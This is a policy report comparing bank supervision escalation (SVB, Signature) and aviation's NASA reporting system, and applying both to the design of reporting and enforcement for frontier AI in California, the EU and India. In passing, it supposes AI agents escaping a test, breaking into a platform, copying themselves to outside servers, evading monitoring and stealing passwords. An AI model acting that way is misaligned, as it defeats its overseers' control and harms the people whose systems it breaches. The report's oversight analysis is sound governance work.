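| Lower rating | Marks the bank down on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 | No |
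| Informal agreement | Commits the bank in writing to a plan of repairs | No |
| Formal order | Binds the bank legally to stop a practice or make repairs | Yes |
| Fine | Charges the bank, or a person who works for it | Yes |
| Removal | Forces out a director or manager | Yes |
| Closure | Puts the bank in the hands of the FDIC | Yes |

The Federal Reserve calls an ordinary finding a "matter requiring attention" and a more urgent one a "matter requiring immediate attention". Examiners also rate a bank's capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (whether it can pay out cash when customers want it) and sensitivity to market risk. They then give an overall rating, which is not an average of the six. According to *Bank Supervision* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the Federal Reserve generally uses informal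 measures for a bank rated 3 overall and formal ones for a bank rated 4 or 5. Supervisors can skip steps in this escalation or stay on one for years.

### Why the early steps are secret

Public criticism of a bank can do unusually large collateral damage. If a newspaper reported that examiners doubted a bank's liquidity, customers with more than the insured $250,000 would have good reason to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals could ruin a bank that might otherwise have recovered. Secrecy lets examiners criticize a bank without setting off a run. It also makes managers more willing to talk. Examiners can demand documents, but they need managers to explain them, and a manager who expected the answers to appear in the press would probably bring a lawyer.

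Because bank examination findings are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether supervisors are doing their job. Depositors can't press a bank to fix problems they don't know about, and Congress can't ask why a finding has been open for three years. The public saw SVB's examination letters only because the Federal Reserve decided, after the bank failed, that the public interest outweighed confidentiality, as its *Silicon Valley Bank Review Supervisory Materials* explains. Internal checks had not made up for the lack of outside scrutiny. Federal Reserve staff in Washington rated the San Francisco Reserve Bank, which supervised SVB, "Strong" or "Effective" every year from 2018 to 2022.

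Having to publish their orders seems to change how supervisors behave. In *Observing Enforcement* (2022), Anya Kleymenova and Rimmy Tomy studied a 1989 law that made bank regulators publish their formal orders. After the change, regulators issued more orders, acted sooner, and relied more on publicly visible signs of trouble. They acted soonest in counties where more people read newspapers, which suggests that they cared about how the public saw them.

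Uninsured deposits fell at banks that received a published order, especially if the press covered it, and failures came faster even though capital and asset quality improved. The law took effect during a banking crisis that would have produced more orders and failures anyway. Kleymenova and Tomy tested for this and still found the effect, but a before-and-after comparison across a crisis can't fully separate the law's effects from those of the crisis.

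### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors, whose deposits were mostly far above the insured limit. Its assets grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value just as its customers began to need their cash. On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had sold bonds and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10, the day California's regulator closed the bank.

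The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, sets out what its supervisors knew and when.

| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 examinations | Noted weak management of interest-rate risk but issued no finding |
| November 2, 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity, two of them for immediate attention |
| Late 2021 | Considered a "deficient" rating for governance and postponed it |
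| May 31, 2022 | Issued three urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 17, 2022 | Lowered the bank's overall rating from 2 to 3 and planned an informal agreement |
| November 15, 2022 | Issued the first finding on interest-rate risk |
| January 2023 | Planned to lower the rating for interest-rate risk |
| March 10, 2023 | Still had the agreement in draft when the bank closed |

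The two urgent liquidity findings had been open for 16 months when SVB failed. Supervisors rated its liquidity "strong" through 2021 and still "satisfactory" in August 2022. On December 1, 2022, the team responsible for the bank warned senior officials in a memo that customers had withdrawn $49 billion that year and that the bank might have to sell bonds at a loss if the withdrawals continued, which is roughly what happened three months later.

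The draft *Memorandum of Understanding* (DFPI, 2023), prepared with California's Department of Financial Protection and Innovation, refers to significant deficiencies that the supervisors had identified in 2020, 2021 and 2022. Four sets of officials had to approve the text, and they also waited to see whether upcoming examinations would add anything to it.

The delay was forbearance, although nobody had formally decided on it. Staff also told the reviewers that they had felt pressure since about 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and gather more evidence before acting, though no written policy required this. In 2021 supervisors told SVB to expect an informal agreement about its information technology, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers would not support it.

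SVB also changed supervisors after it crossed the $100 billion threshold for stricter supervision in early 2021, and there was no plan for the handover. The old team had just rated the bank satisfactory, so the new team felt it needed stronger evidence to contradict that rating. Senior officials had also discouraged supervisors from applying large-bank standards before a bank reached the threshold. Supervision was short-staffed too, as bank assets grew by 37% between 2016 and 2022 while the Federal Reserve's supervision headcount fell by 3%.

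The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* describe a supervisory approach that was "too deliberative" and focused on accumulating evidence. Critics of the review replied that supervisors had been assertive enough, but about the wrong things. The list of findings partly supports the critics, since 13 of the 31 concerned information technology, data or cybersecurity and only seven concerned liquidity or interest-rate risk. Both explanations can be true, because supervisors spent much of their effort on problems that did not cause the bank to fail and were also slow to act on the ones that did.

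A faster agreement might not have saved SVB. By August 2022 interest rates had already risen sharply, so the bank could have reduced its exposure only by accepting large losses. Supervisors had a better opportunity in 2021, when SVB's bonds were still worth roughly what it had paid for them. Even then they would have needed to insist on changes to the balance sheet, because SVB tended to change the assumptions in its risk models instead of reducing the risk.

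### What the auditors found

GAO concluded in March 2024 that the Federal Reserve had explained its concerns to SVB clearly but had no clear rule for when to escalate. Its guidance listed ten factors for examiners to consider, including the number of open findings, but set no threshold for that number. SVB had about three times as many open findings as the average bank in its group. Federal Reserve officials defended the guidance, saying examiners need discretion to deal with each bank's circumstances and new kinds of risk.

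The FDIC had been slower still with Signature Bank in New York, which failed two days after SVB. It first criticized Signature's liquidity planning in 2018, and those criticisms were still open five years later. The FDIC took its first enforcement action the day before the bank failed. In August 2023 it told examiners to consider escalating any serious finding that a bank had not corrected by the end of an examination cycle, and to explain in writing any decision not to escalate. Under that rule, examiners would have had to consider escalation at Signature as early as 2019, though they could still have decided against it.

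In a follow-up audit that November, GAO reviewed all 6,775 findings that the OCC had issued between January 2018 and May 2023. It estimated that banks had resolved 72% within two years and another 12% within three. The remaining 16% took longer than three years, the point at which OCC policy favors harsher measures. The OCC was not necessarily lax, since some repairs to old computer systems take years, and about half of the 2018 findings still open in 2023 were linked to enforcement actions.

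GAO gives one example of the OCC escalating as the enforcement pyramid recommends. The OCC criticized a small bank's risk management, examined its financial technology business three months later, and then took an informal action that required a safety plan. When the bank ignored the plan and kept growing, the OCC took a formal action. GAO found no case in its sample where the OCC should have escalated under its own criteria and didn't, but it chose the sample by judgment rather than at random, so the result may not hold for other banks.

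The Federal Reserve and the FDIC had weaknesses that better criteria alone would not fix. Since 2021 the Federal Reserve has had a rule against taking enforcement action merely because a bank ignored its guidance, and most of its expectations about governance exist only as guidance. The OCC, by contrast, put its governance expectations into enforceable standards in 2014. Some FDIC examiners complained that managers had changed the examiners' conclusions without consulting them.

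Little has changed since then. According to GAO's tracking page, Federal Reserve staff were still evaluating their escalation procedures in August 2026, more than two years after agreeing to revise them. The FDIC has improved how it tracks findings, but GAO lists the four other recommendations from the second audit as open.

### Taking the decision away from supervisors

In 1991, Congress had tried to prevent this kind of delay. In the 1980s, regulators had allowed many insolvent banks and savings institutions to stay open, hoping they would recover. The insurance funds lost more than $125 billion, according to GAO's *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (1996). An earlier audit, GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991), looked at 72 banks struggling to meet capital standards. In about half of them, supervision neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the causes of the shortage. All three federal regulators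 preferred to work informally.

Waiting is dangerous because a failing bank's owners have little left to lose. Suppose a bank owes $1 million more than it owns. If the supervisor closes it, the deposit insurance fund loses $1 million and the owners get nothing. If the supervisor waits, the owners can make risky loans with an even chance of gaining $10 million or losing $14 million. The loans lose $2 million on average, but the owners take the gamble because they end up with $9 million if it succeeds and are no worse off if it fails. The fund loses nothing if the gamble succeeds and $15 million if it fails, so its average loss rises to $7.5 million. The supervisor may prefer to wait too, because closing the bank causes a public failure today, while waiting may leave the failure to a successor.

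The 1991 law introduced "prompt corrective action", which ties a supervisor's response to a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. Supervisors measure capital with several ratios, and the worst one determines the bank's category. The table uses common equity as a share of risk-weighted assets, except in its last row.

| Category | Ratio | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 6.5% or more | None |
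| Adequately capitalized | 4.5% to 6.5% | Limits on some deposits bought through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 4.5% | A plan to restore capital, and limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 3% | Pressure to raise capital, merge or replace managers |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Closure, normally within 90 days |

Setting the consequences for each capital ratio in law makes the threat of closure more credible. A supervisor doesn't have to prove that managers behaved badly, and a bank gains less from lobbying for time. Owners know the consequences in advance, so they have a reason to raise capital before their bank's ratio falls too far. The law still leaves some room for delay. The FDIC's *Formal and Informal Enforcement Actions Manual* (2022) includes procedures for postponing the closure of a critically undercapitalized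 bank, as well as an exception to closure.

A capital ratio can also look healthy long after a bank is in danger. Take a bank with $10 billion in cash, $60 billion in bonds and $30 billion in loans, funded by $92 billion of deposits and $8 billion of capital. Interest rates rise and the bonds lose 15% of their value, or $9 billion, which is more than the bank's capital. If the bank plans to hold the bonds until they mature, accounting rules let it keep them on its books at cost, so it still reports $8 billion of capital.

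Depositors then ask for $30 billion. The bank pays $10 billion from its cash and raises the other $20 billion by selling bonds it had valued at about $23.5 billion, losing $3.5 billion on the sale. If it must also revalue its remaining bonds, its reported capital falls to minus $1 billion. It has gone from well capitalized to insolvent within days, without passing through the categories in which supervisors were supposed to act.

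Much the same happened in 2023, when SVB and Signature failed. At the end of 2022, the common equity ratio was 12% at SVB's parent company and 10% at Signature, so prompt corrective action required nothing of either. GAO first estimated the cost of the two failures to the insurance fund at $22.5 billion and later put the net loss at $3.2 billion.

The rule also didn't prevent heavy losses in the previous crisis. More than 300 banks failed between 2007 and mid-2011, at a cost to the fund of almost $60 billion, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). We can't tell from these figures whether the rule reduced the losses, because nobody knows how long supervisors would have waited without it.

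GAO has recommended since 2011 that regulators consider triggers based on other warning signs, such as interest-rate risk, concentrated lending or poor management. Congress had already given regulators a version of this power, but made its use largely optional in 1994. Federal Reserve officials said they had not used it to escalate a concern, and FDIC officials said they had used it three times since January 2018. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act ordered the Federal Reserve to write early-warning triggers for large bank companies, but the Federal Reserve never finished the rule it proposed in 2012.

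FDIC officials fairly objected to new triggers because the warning signs from the last crisis may not be the right ones for the next. A bank can also manipulate a measure that it calculates itself, as SVB did with its risk models. GAO cites a sensible compromise from the Bank for International Settlements, an organization of central banks, in which fixed rules set the minimum response and supervisors can always do more. An AI regulator that wanted automatic triggers would first have to find something as measurable as a bank's capital.

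### Do strict supervisors get less honest accounts?

If harsh treatment makes companies hide problems, banks should look healthier on paper when their supervisor is strict. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) could test this in *Inconsistent Regulators* because federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks. The law sets the rotation, so banks can't choose the milder examiner and supervisors can't choose the weaker banks. Both supervisors use the same rating scale.

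Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors, who reversed some of the downgrades when their turn to examine a bank came. Banks also reported more bad loans, lower profits and higher capital ratios under federal supervisors. The loans are unlikely to have worsened each time a federal examiner arrived, so the most plausible explanation is that strict examiners made banks report losses that lenient ones had let them delay reporting.

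Agarwal and colleagues also found more bank failures, and less repayment of government aid, where state supervisors were more lenient than federal ones. This evidence is weaker than the comparison within banks, because states differ in many ways besides their supervisors. State officials objected that two of the four researchers worked for the Federal Reserve, one of the supervisors being compared.

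Supervisors can be too lenient without being corrupt. The 2012 working paper by Agarwal and colleagues suggested that industry capture explained some of the differences between states. But the published version found no support for self-interest, such as supervisors hoping for jobs at banks. It pointed to state supervisors' greater concern for the local economy and, to some extent, their more limited resources.

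Anna Costello, João Granja and Joseph Weber looked more directly at honesty in *Do Strict Regulators Increase the Transparency of Banks?* (2019). They combined the earlier study's measure of strictness with data on banks' corrections to their quarterly financial reports. Banks with stricter regulators were more likely to correct their reported income downward. The effect was stronger for banks with riskier assets and in the period before a downturn, when hidden losses matter most.

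Banks can be honest with strict supervisors partly because examiners can open the loan files. A bank that hides a bad loan from a strict examiner may well be caught, so detection rises along with severity. Neither study shows what would happen if a regulator became harsher without being able to inspect the records, which is closer to the situation of an American state that relies on AI developers' reports. Both studies also concern losses that a bank must report anyway, not near misses it could keep to itself.

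### The changes of 2025 and 2026

American regulators have since made it harder for supervisors to escalate, partly in response to SVB. On August 27, 2026, the OCC and the FDIC adopted a rule titled *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026). It took effect on November 2, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). Congress lets the agencies issue formal orders against an "unsafe or unsound practice" but never defined the phrase. Courts have often used a 1966 description, which covers imprudent conduct whose "possible consequences" include abnormal risk or loss.

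Under the new definition, the conduct must be imprudent. It must also either have materially harmed the bank's finances or, if it continues, be likely to do so or to put the insurance fund at material risk. Possible harm is no longer enough. The agencies declined to say how probable harm must be to count as "likely", or how soon it must come.

The rule also limits when examiners can issue findings. The agencies had proposed to allow them only for breaches of banking law and for imprudent conduct that had caused, or could reasonably be expected to cause, material financial harm. Cooley's *FDIC, OCC Redefine ‘Unsafe or Unsound Practices’ and Raise Bar for MRAs* (2026) describes the final standard for issuing findings as more stringent than the old one, with material financial risk taking priority over policies and processes. Examiners can still raise lesser concerns as suggestions. The Federal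 Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

Supporters say that examiners had too much power and used it on the wrong problems. The American Action Forum (2026), a center-right policy group, argues that findings were supposed to be informal but often worked as orders. One bank's private instructions could become a rule for the industry without public debate. The agencies cite SVB as a reason to focus on material financial risks. Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026) notes that the OCC also published its internal manual on findings for the first time. This should make it easier to tell whether examiners follow the manual.

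Critics replied that once serious harm is likely, it is often too late to prevent it. They also said that supervisors would be unable to act on improbable but severe dangers, and that weak procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies answered that this last claim did not match their experience. They accepted another criticism, that an individual at a large bank could cause a sizeable loss without endangering the whole bank, and removed individuals from the definition.

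The Federal Reserve changed its ratings for large bank companies in November 2025. A company with one "deficient" rating out of three can now count as well managed, and such a rating no longer creates a presumption that supervisors will take enforcement action. SVB's parent company had one deficient rating in August 2022, for governance, and supervisors began drafting an agreement because of that presumption.

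Supporters of a narrower focus are probably right that it would have drawn more attention to SVB's bonds and less to its passwords. But most of the liquidity findings in 2021 concerned weak stress tests and poor contingency plans at a bank whose finances still looked strong. Supervisors were already hesitating because they thought they lacked proof, and under the new definition they would have needed more proof to issue a formal order.

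## Who should receive incident reports, and may the reports be used to punish?

Bank examiners do not disclose to the public what they learn about a bank, but they can use all of it against the bank. When American pilots report their own mistakes, NASA publishes the reports without their names, and the aviation regulator may not use the reports to punish them. People call both arrangements confidential, but only the one for pilots protects against punishment.

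### Four protections

| Protection | What it prevents | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The press and public reading the report | Use by any authority that has the report, and usually a court order to produce it in a lawsuit |
| Bar on use | The enforcer relying on the report as evidence | The same facts, if the enforcer finds them another way, and lawsuits by anyone the bar doesn't cover |
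| Immunity | A penalty for the conduct reported | Other authorities, private lawsuits and lost customers |
| Anonymity | Anyone learning who made the report | The company that the report describes |

In the earlier example, a developer's model worked unmonitored from Saturday to Monday while nobody answered the alarms. If the developer's report is only confidential, the attorney general can read it and sue. If the law also bars the state from using the report, the attorney general can demand the alarm logs and prove the same facts from those. Immunity would end that state's case, but not a case brought by another state or an injured customer. Anonymity would protect an engineer who told the state what happened, but it would do little for the developer, because so few companies train such models that the details would probably identify it.

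A rule against using incident reports to punish the companies that file them protects those companies much more if it also covers evidence that the enforcer found by following up the report. Otherwise an official can read the report, learn which logs to ask for, and use the logs in court without mentioning the report. But under the broader rule, the state may have to show that it would have found the logs without the report, and a company that expects an investigation could rush to file a report so that the evidence can't be used against it.

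As the earlier arithmetic showed, confidentiality can prevent most of the collateral harm from reporting while it lasts, whereas immunity removes only the penalty. Neither is reliably enough on its own. Immunity had some effect on disclosure among American polluters, but legal privilege for audit documents had none.

### Reporting to NASA instead of the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a voluntary reporting program in April 1975. That August it arranged for NASA to run the program, expecting people to report more if the regulator never saw their names. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current terms. Pilots, controllers, mechanics, flight attendants and anyone else can report a hazard or a mistake, whether or not it broke a rule.

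Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, which NASA's analysts can use to ask questions. They then stamp the strip with the date and return it as a receipt, normally without keeping a copy. They delete anything else that could identify the people involved, and only then send urgent warnings to the FAA. NASA bars the system's analysts and managers from holding continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline. According to the FAA, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

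The reporter gets two further protections. The FAA may not use a report, or information derived from it, in an enforcement action. It also waives the penalty for some violations that it discovers by other means. Suppose a pilot climbs above the assigned altitude by mistake and a controller sees it on radar. The FAA can build a case from the radar data and find that the pilot broke the rules. It will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if four conditions hold:

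1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified.
3. The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
4. The pilot can prove that he or she reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when he or she knew or should have known about it.

The finding of a violation still stands, so the pilot can't use the waiver again for five years. This restriction and the exclusion of deliberate violations limit how much the program weakens deterrence.

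Pilots have little to lose by filing a report with NASA. Filing doesn't change their chance of being caught, and it removes the penalty if they are caught anyway. In the economic model of self-reporting, a company that reports itself makes detection certain in exchange for a smaller penalty. To get the same protection as pilots, AI developers would need the body that receives reports to be similarly separate from the one that enforces the rules, because a reduced fine would still leave detection certain.

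The protection does not extend to accidents or crimes. NASA forwards accident reports, with names attached, to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. It forwards reports of crimes, also with names, to the FAA and the Justice Department. The system is therefore built for learning from near misses and ordinary errors, and a similar system for AI would not protect reports of a death or a deliberate breach of a safety framework.

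### Programs for companies

NASA's system mainly protects individuals, whereas AI laws put the duty to report on companies. Aviation treats companies differently.

Employees of many airlines can report through an Aviation Safety Action Program. At PSA Airlines, a regional carrier, a committee from the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA reviews these reports. Because the regulator helps decide how to respond, reporting this way requires more trust than sending a form to NASA. The regulator's agreement not to punish someone also does not bind private plaintiffs, and American courts have disagreed about whether plaintiffs can obtain the reports. After a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, a federal court in Florida gave the airline's reports limited protection, but after a 2006 crash in Lexington, Kentucky, a federal court there ordered the airline to hand its reports over.

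Airlines can also disclose their own violations directly to the FAA, and the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016) lets companies that design or make aircraft do the same. In general, the FAA forgoes a fine if an airline's violation was inadvertent and the airline reported it before the agency found out, stopped it at once, and agreed on a lasting fix. This is closer to the EPA's Audit Policy than to NASA's system. *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure*, an article in the trade magazine AviationPros, warns that the FAA can refuse to forgo the fine, and even shut a company down, if the disclosure makes it doubt that the company is qualified to operate.

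The FAA can also be too willing to accept a disclosure. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the agency that it had missed mandatory inspections for fuselage cracks on 46 jets. It kept flying the jets for about another week, on nearly 1,500 flights, and the FAA supervisor for the airline's maintenance accepted the disclosure anyway. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and Southwest agreed in 2009 to pay $7.5 million. The FAA could have grounded the jets, but because the arrangement was private, one official's decision allowed the danger to continue until colleagues exposed it.

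### Has protected reporting made flying safer?

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) describes NASA's system as the gold standard for voluntary reporting. The system has received more than two million reports and revealed hazards that no other source had. This is good evidence that protected reporting produces information, but weaker evidence that the system prevents accidents, since aircraft, training and collision warnings all improved over the same decades.

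Having NASA receive the reports is not enough to make a reporting system succeed. The US railroad regulator copied the aviation system, again with NASA running it, but only 23 of about 800 railroads joined, and some later left because they thought the program was ineffective. Wei and Heim attribute the aviation system's success partly to the FAA's early work to win over the industry, including consulting it on the design.

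Reporting programs can also fail when organizations don't recognize the danger that reports describe. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) lists many warnings from the years before. Between February 2020 and October 2024, pilots filed 85 reports through their airlines' programs about close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport. Radar-based data showed helicopters on two routes passing within 500 feet of airplanes between five and six times a month. The FAA, PSA Airlines, and the pilots' and controllers' unions all failed to recognize the risk of a collision.

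Stronger protection for reporters probably wouldn't have prevented the crash, because the FAA already had access to the reports and the radar data. It hadn't used the radar data to track close encounters, and it had failed to act on recommendations from local controllers, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*. In November 2026, the National Academies' *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed* reported that the FAA had often corrected breaches of procedure without working out what had allowed the hazards to develop, and had not consistently checked whether its corrections reduced the risk.

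Three weeks earlier, an FAA order had exempted information shared voluntarily through a government and industry safety partnership from public-records requests (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*). The order doesn't cover possible crimes, falsification, recklessness or drug and alcohol abuse, and the FAA may still publish findings without names. The FAA argued that companies might otherwise hold back sensitive information. That is plausible, but after the collision the bigger concern is whether the FAA will analyze what it receives, and the order makes that harder for outsiders to check.

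### Learning and accountability

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, medicine and rail, to see what a reporting system for AI could borrow. They compared systems on seven dimensions. The most important is whether a system is meant to learn from incidents or to hold somebody accountable for them. The table applies their dimensions to NASA's reporting system and three arrangements for AI.

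| Dimension | NASA's aviation system | California | European Union | India's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning | Both | Both | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Anyone, to NASA | Developers and the public, to the emergency office | Developers, to the AI Office | Organizations and individuals, to a national database |
| Type of incident | Safety | Safety and security | Safety, security and rights | Safety, security and rights |
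| How far the danger had gone | Hazards and near misses | Mostly actual harm | Mostly actual harm | Mostly actual harm |
| Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory for developers | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Who learns the reporter's identity | NASA, briefly | The office and agencies it shares with | The AI Office | Not settled, but confidential |
| What follows | Warnings and published findings | Possible referral, yearly summaries | Possible investigation and fine | Analysis of risks |

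Wei and Heim found that few incident reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because the two purposes call for opposite designs. Learning requires many reports of small events, which people will send only if they feel safe, while accountability requires names and consequences. They therefore suggest that a government that wants both may need more than one system.

Minor incidents matter for learning because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of the reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Wei and Heim report that researchers broadly agree that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss. In a survey of health care workers, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept the reports out of court, though their actual behavior might differ.

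Reports to an enforcer can still reduce harm. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. These laws reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by about 10% on average, possibly because companies took more care. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there didn't report them even when thieves had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole had about 13% fewer complaints about data breaches. This is some of the best evidence for combining reporting with enforcement, but breach laws usually require companies to tell their customers too. Breaches are also more likely to be discovered without a report than a model's misbehavior inside a laboratory is.

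### What the AI rules protect

In California, incident reports already go to an agency that can't sue over them, the Office of Emergency Services. But the office may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, though it must first consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The law doesn't bar the attorney general from using a report that the office passes on, so developers get little protection beyond confidentiality from the public. Illinois separates reporting from enforcement even less, because developers there report directly to the attorney general.

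Besides incident reports, Cal OES uses its portal to collect large developers' summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These are due every three months unless a developer sets another reasonable schedule. The summaries could help the office judge whether the developer should have expected an incident. It would also be useful to an attorney general for another state agency to have a history of the developer's own risk assessments.

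From January 2027, the office must produce a yearly report that anonymizes and combines information about the incidents. Reports are easy to anonymize in aviation, where thousands of people might have made the same mistake. In frontier AI, a sentence about agents that escaped a test and broke into a model-sharing platform would identify OpenAI. If developers file only a few reports a year, the office can publish very little detail without revealing which developers were involved.

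In the EU, the same office, the AI Office, receives the reports, investigates violations and prepares the European Commission's fines. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but this doesn't stop them from using a report in a case against the company that filed it.

Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice recognize, in one of its recitals, that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This helps a developer somewhat, because the AI Office can't treat the mere existence of a report as a confession. But the recital doesn't grant immunity or bar use of the report, so a report that describes ignored alarms is still evidence that staff ignored them.

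Near misses reach the AI Office by a different route. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that a near miss can require a developer to update its safety framework or its report on the model, but only if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that the event materially undermined its case that the risks were acceptable. The developer therefore decides whether to report a near miss, even though it has the most to lose from reporting it.

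Schwab and colleagues surveyed the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own. Only India had deliberately separated reporting from penalties. In the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), a committee set up by the country's electronics and IT ministry proposed a national database of AI incidents. Organizations would report their own incidents confidentially and "without the threat of penalties", and officials would use the reports to find patterns of harm. The database was still a proposal at the end of July 2026.

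The committee did not specify which protection it meant. It could have meant that nobody will be penalized for failing to report, that regulators can't use a report as evidence, or that they won't punish the conduct itself. General immunity seems unlikely, because the committee also wanted regulators to enforce existing laws when the use of AI breaks them. A December release from India's Press Information Bureau (2025) confirmed that each sector's regulator would remain responsible for enforcement. Those regulators could also run local databases that feed the national one, so a bank might have to report to the authority that can fine it.

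The committee's more useful idea is to keep people's complaints separate from the incident database. Someone harmed by an AI system would complain to the organization that used it, which would have to offer a way to seek a remedy. Victims would then not have to rely only on a company's confidential report to get the harm addressed.

### Should the receiver be able to punish?

An agency that collects reports but doesn't enforce the rules is more likely to hear about embarrassing events. Wei and Heim add that regulators sometimes prefer not to ask for reports, because a long list of incidents makes their own oversight look bad. An agency without enforcement powers has less reason to worry about that. Companies that fear lawsuits can also end up keeping fewer records, which leaves their own engineers with less to learn from.

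Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would work as well for AI, because developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Airlines' reporting programs also depend on unions, which AI companies mostly don't have. And close cooperation between a few large companies and one agency could lead to regulatory capture.

A body that only collects reports can't order a response to an incident. If a developer reported that a model had copied itself to an outside server, a body like NASA would have to call an official who could, and that official would want to know whose model it was. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) made a related case for connecting reports to enforcement. They argued that existing regulators could often address the risks that reports reveal, and that the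 reports could show where new powers are needed.

Removing names also hides repeated failures. NASA doesn't keep a file on each pilot, so it can't tell when a pilot has made the same error three times. This matters little in aviation, because one pilot's errors are a small part of the danger and the FAA has other ways to check on pilots. In frontier AI, three monitoring failures at one developer would mean something very different from one failure at each of three developers. A receiver could keep the names and refuse to pass them on, but it would then know about a persistent danger that it had no power to end. The nuclear industry's own inspectors could keep their criticism private partly because the NRC could read it and close a plant.

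Other developers usually need to know how an incident happened, but seldom whose it was. For example, a description of how agents got around a common type of monitoring would let developers check their own systems for the same weakness. Whoever receives the report would have to withhold some details until developers had fixed it, since the description could also help an attacker.

Victims need more information. A company whose passwords an AI agent has stolen must quickly learn which ones were taken. Once it knows, it can work out who was responsible and sue. Only a legislature could protect the developer from that, by taking away the victim's right to sue. The public should also receive some information, since American bank regulators acted sooner once they had to publish their orders.

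The case for a separate receiver is therefore strongest for near misses, where there is no victim to warn or compensate. Enforcers would also lose very little, since a protected channel for near misses would mainly bring in reports that the American state laws don't require. When an incident causes serious harm, the enforcer needs access to the report. Aviation reporting is divided the same way, and accident reports go to the authorities with the names attached.

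That division is easier to make in aviation, where a crash is obvious. An AI developer could describe a reportable deception by its model as a simple monitoring failure and send it to the protected channel. NASA's analysts can recognize an accident from the report form, but the recipient of an AI incident report would often need the model's logs to tell whether the developer had chosen the right channel.

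## Can AI regulators make the threat of escalation credible?

A regulator that needs a developer's logs to check an incident report must be able to demand them, and the developer must believe that refusing would lead to something worse than handing them over. The European Union has come closest to giving a frontier AI regulator this power. On August 2, 2026, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained the power to investigate and penalize their developers. By early December, it had asked many questions but had not issued any fines.

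### Europe's enforcement pyramid

The AI Office's powers fit the enforcement pyramid well, with several steps between a conversation and a ban.

| Measure, mildest first | What it involves | Known use by December 6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | Informal talks about how a developer assesses and reduces risks | Regular since August 2025 |
| Request for information | A formal demand for documents or answers | More than 30 companies in August; further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in October |
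| Evaluation | Tests of the model by the office or by experts it appoints | None announced |
| Required measures | An instruction to comply or to reduce a risk | None announced |
| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover | None |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Limits on offering the model in the EU, or its removal | None |

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes dialogue as "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases that dialogue doesn't resolve.

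If a developer ignores a request for information, the Commission can send another, and the developer risks a fine if it ignores that one too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Incomplete or misleading answers can also lead to a fine, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026).

If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, up to everything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did. METR's investigators had much less access at OpenAI, where their agreement excluded the company's safeguards. But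 testing a model may not reveal who ignored an alarm last month, so the office would still need the company's records.

Before demanding access or ordering repairs, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and declare that it sees no reason to go further. This may be the most useful step in the pyramid, because it lets the developer end the matter by fixing the problem.

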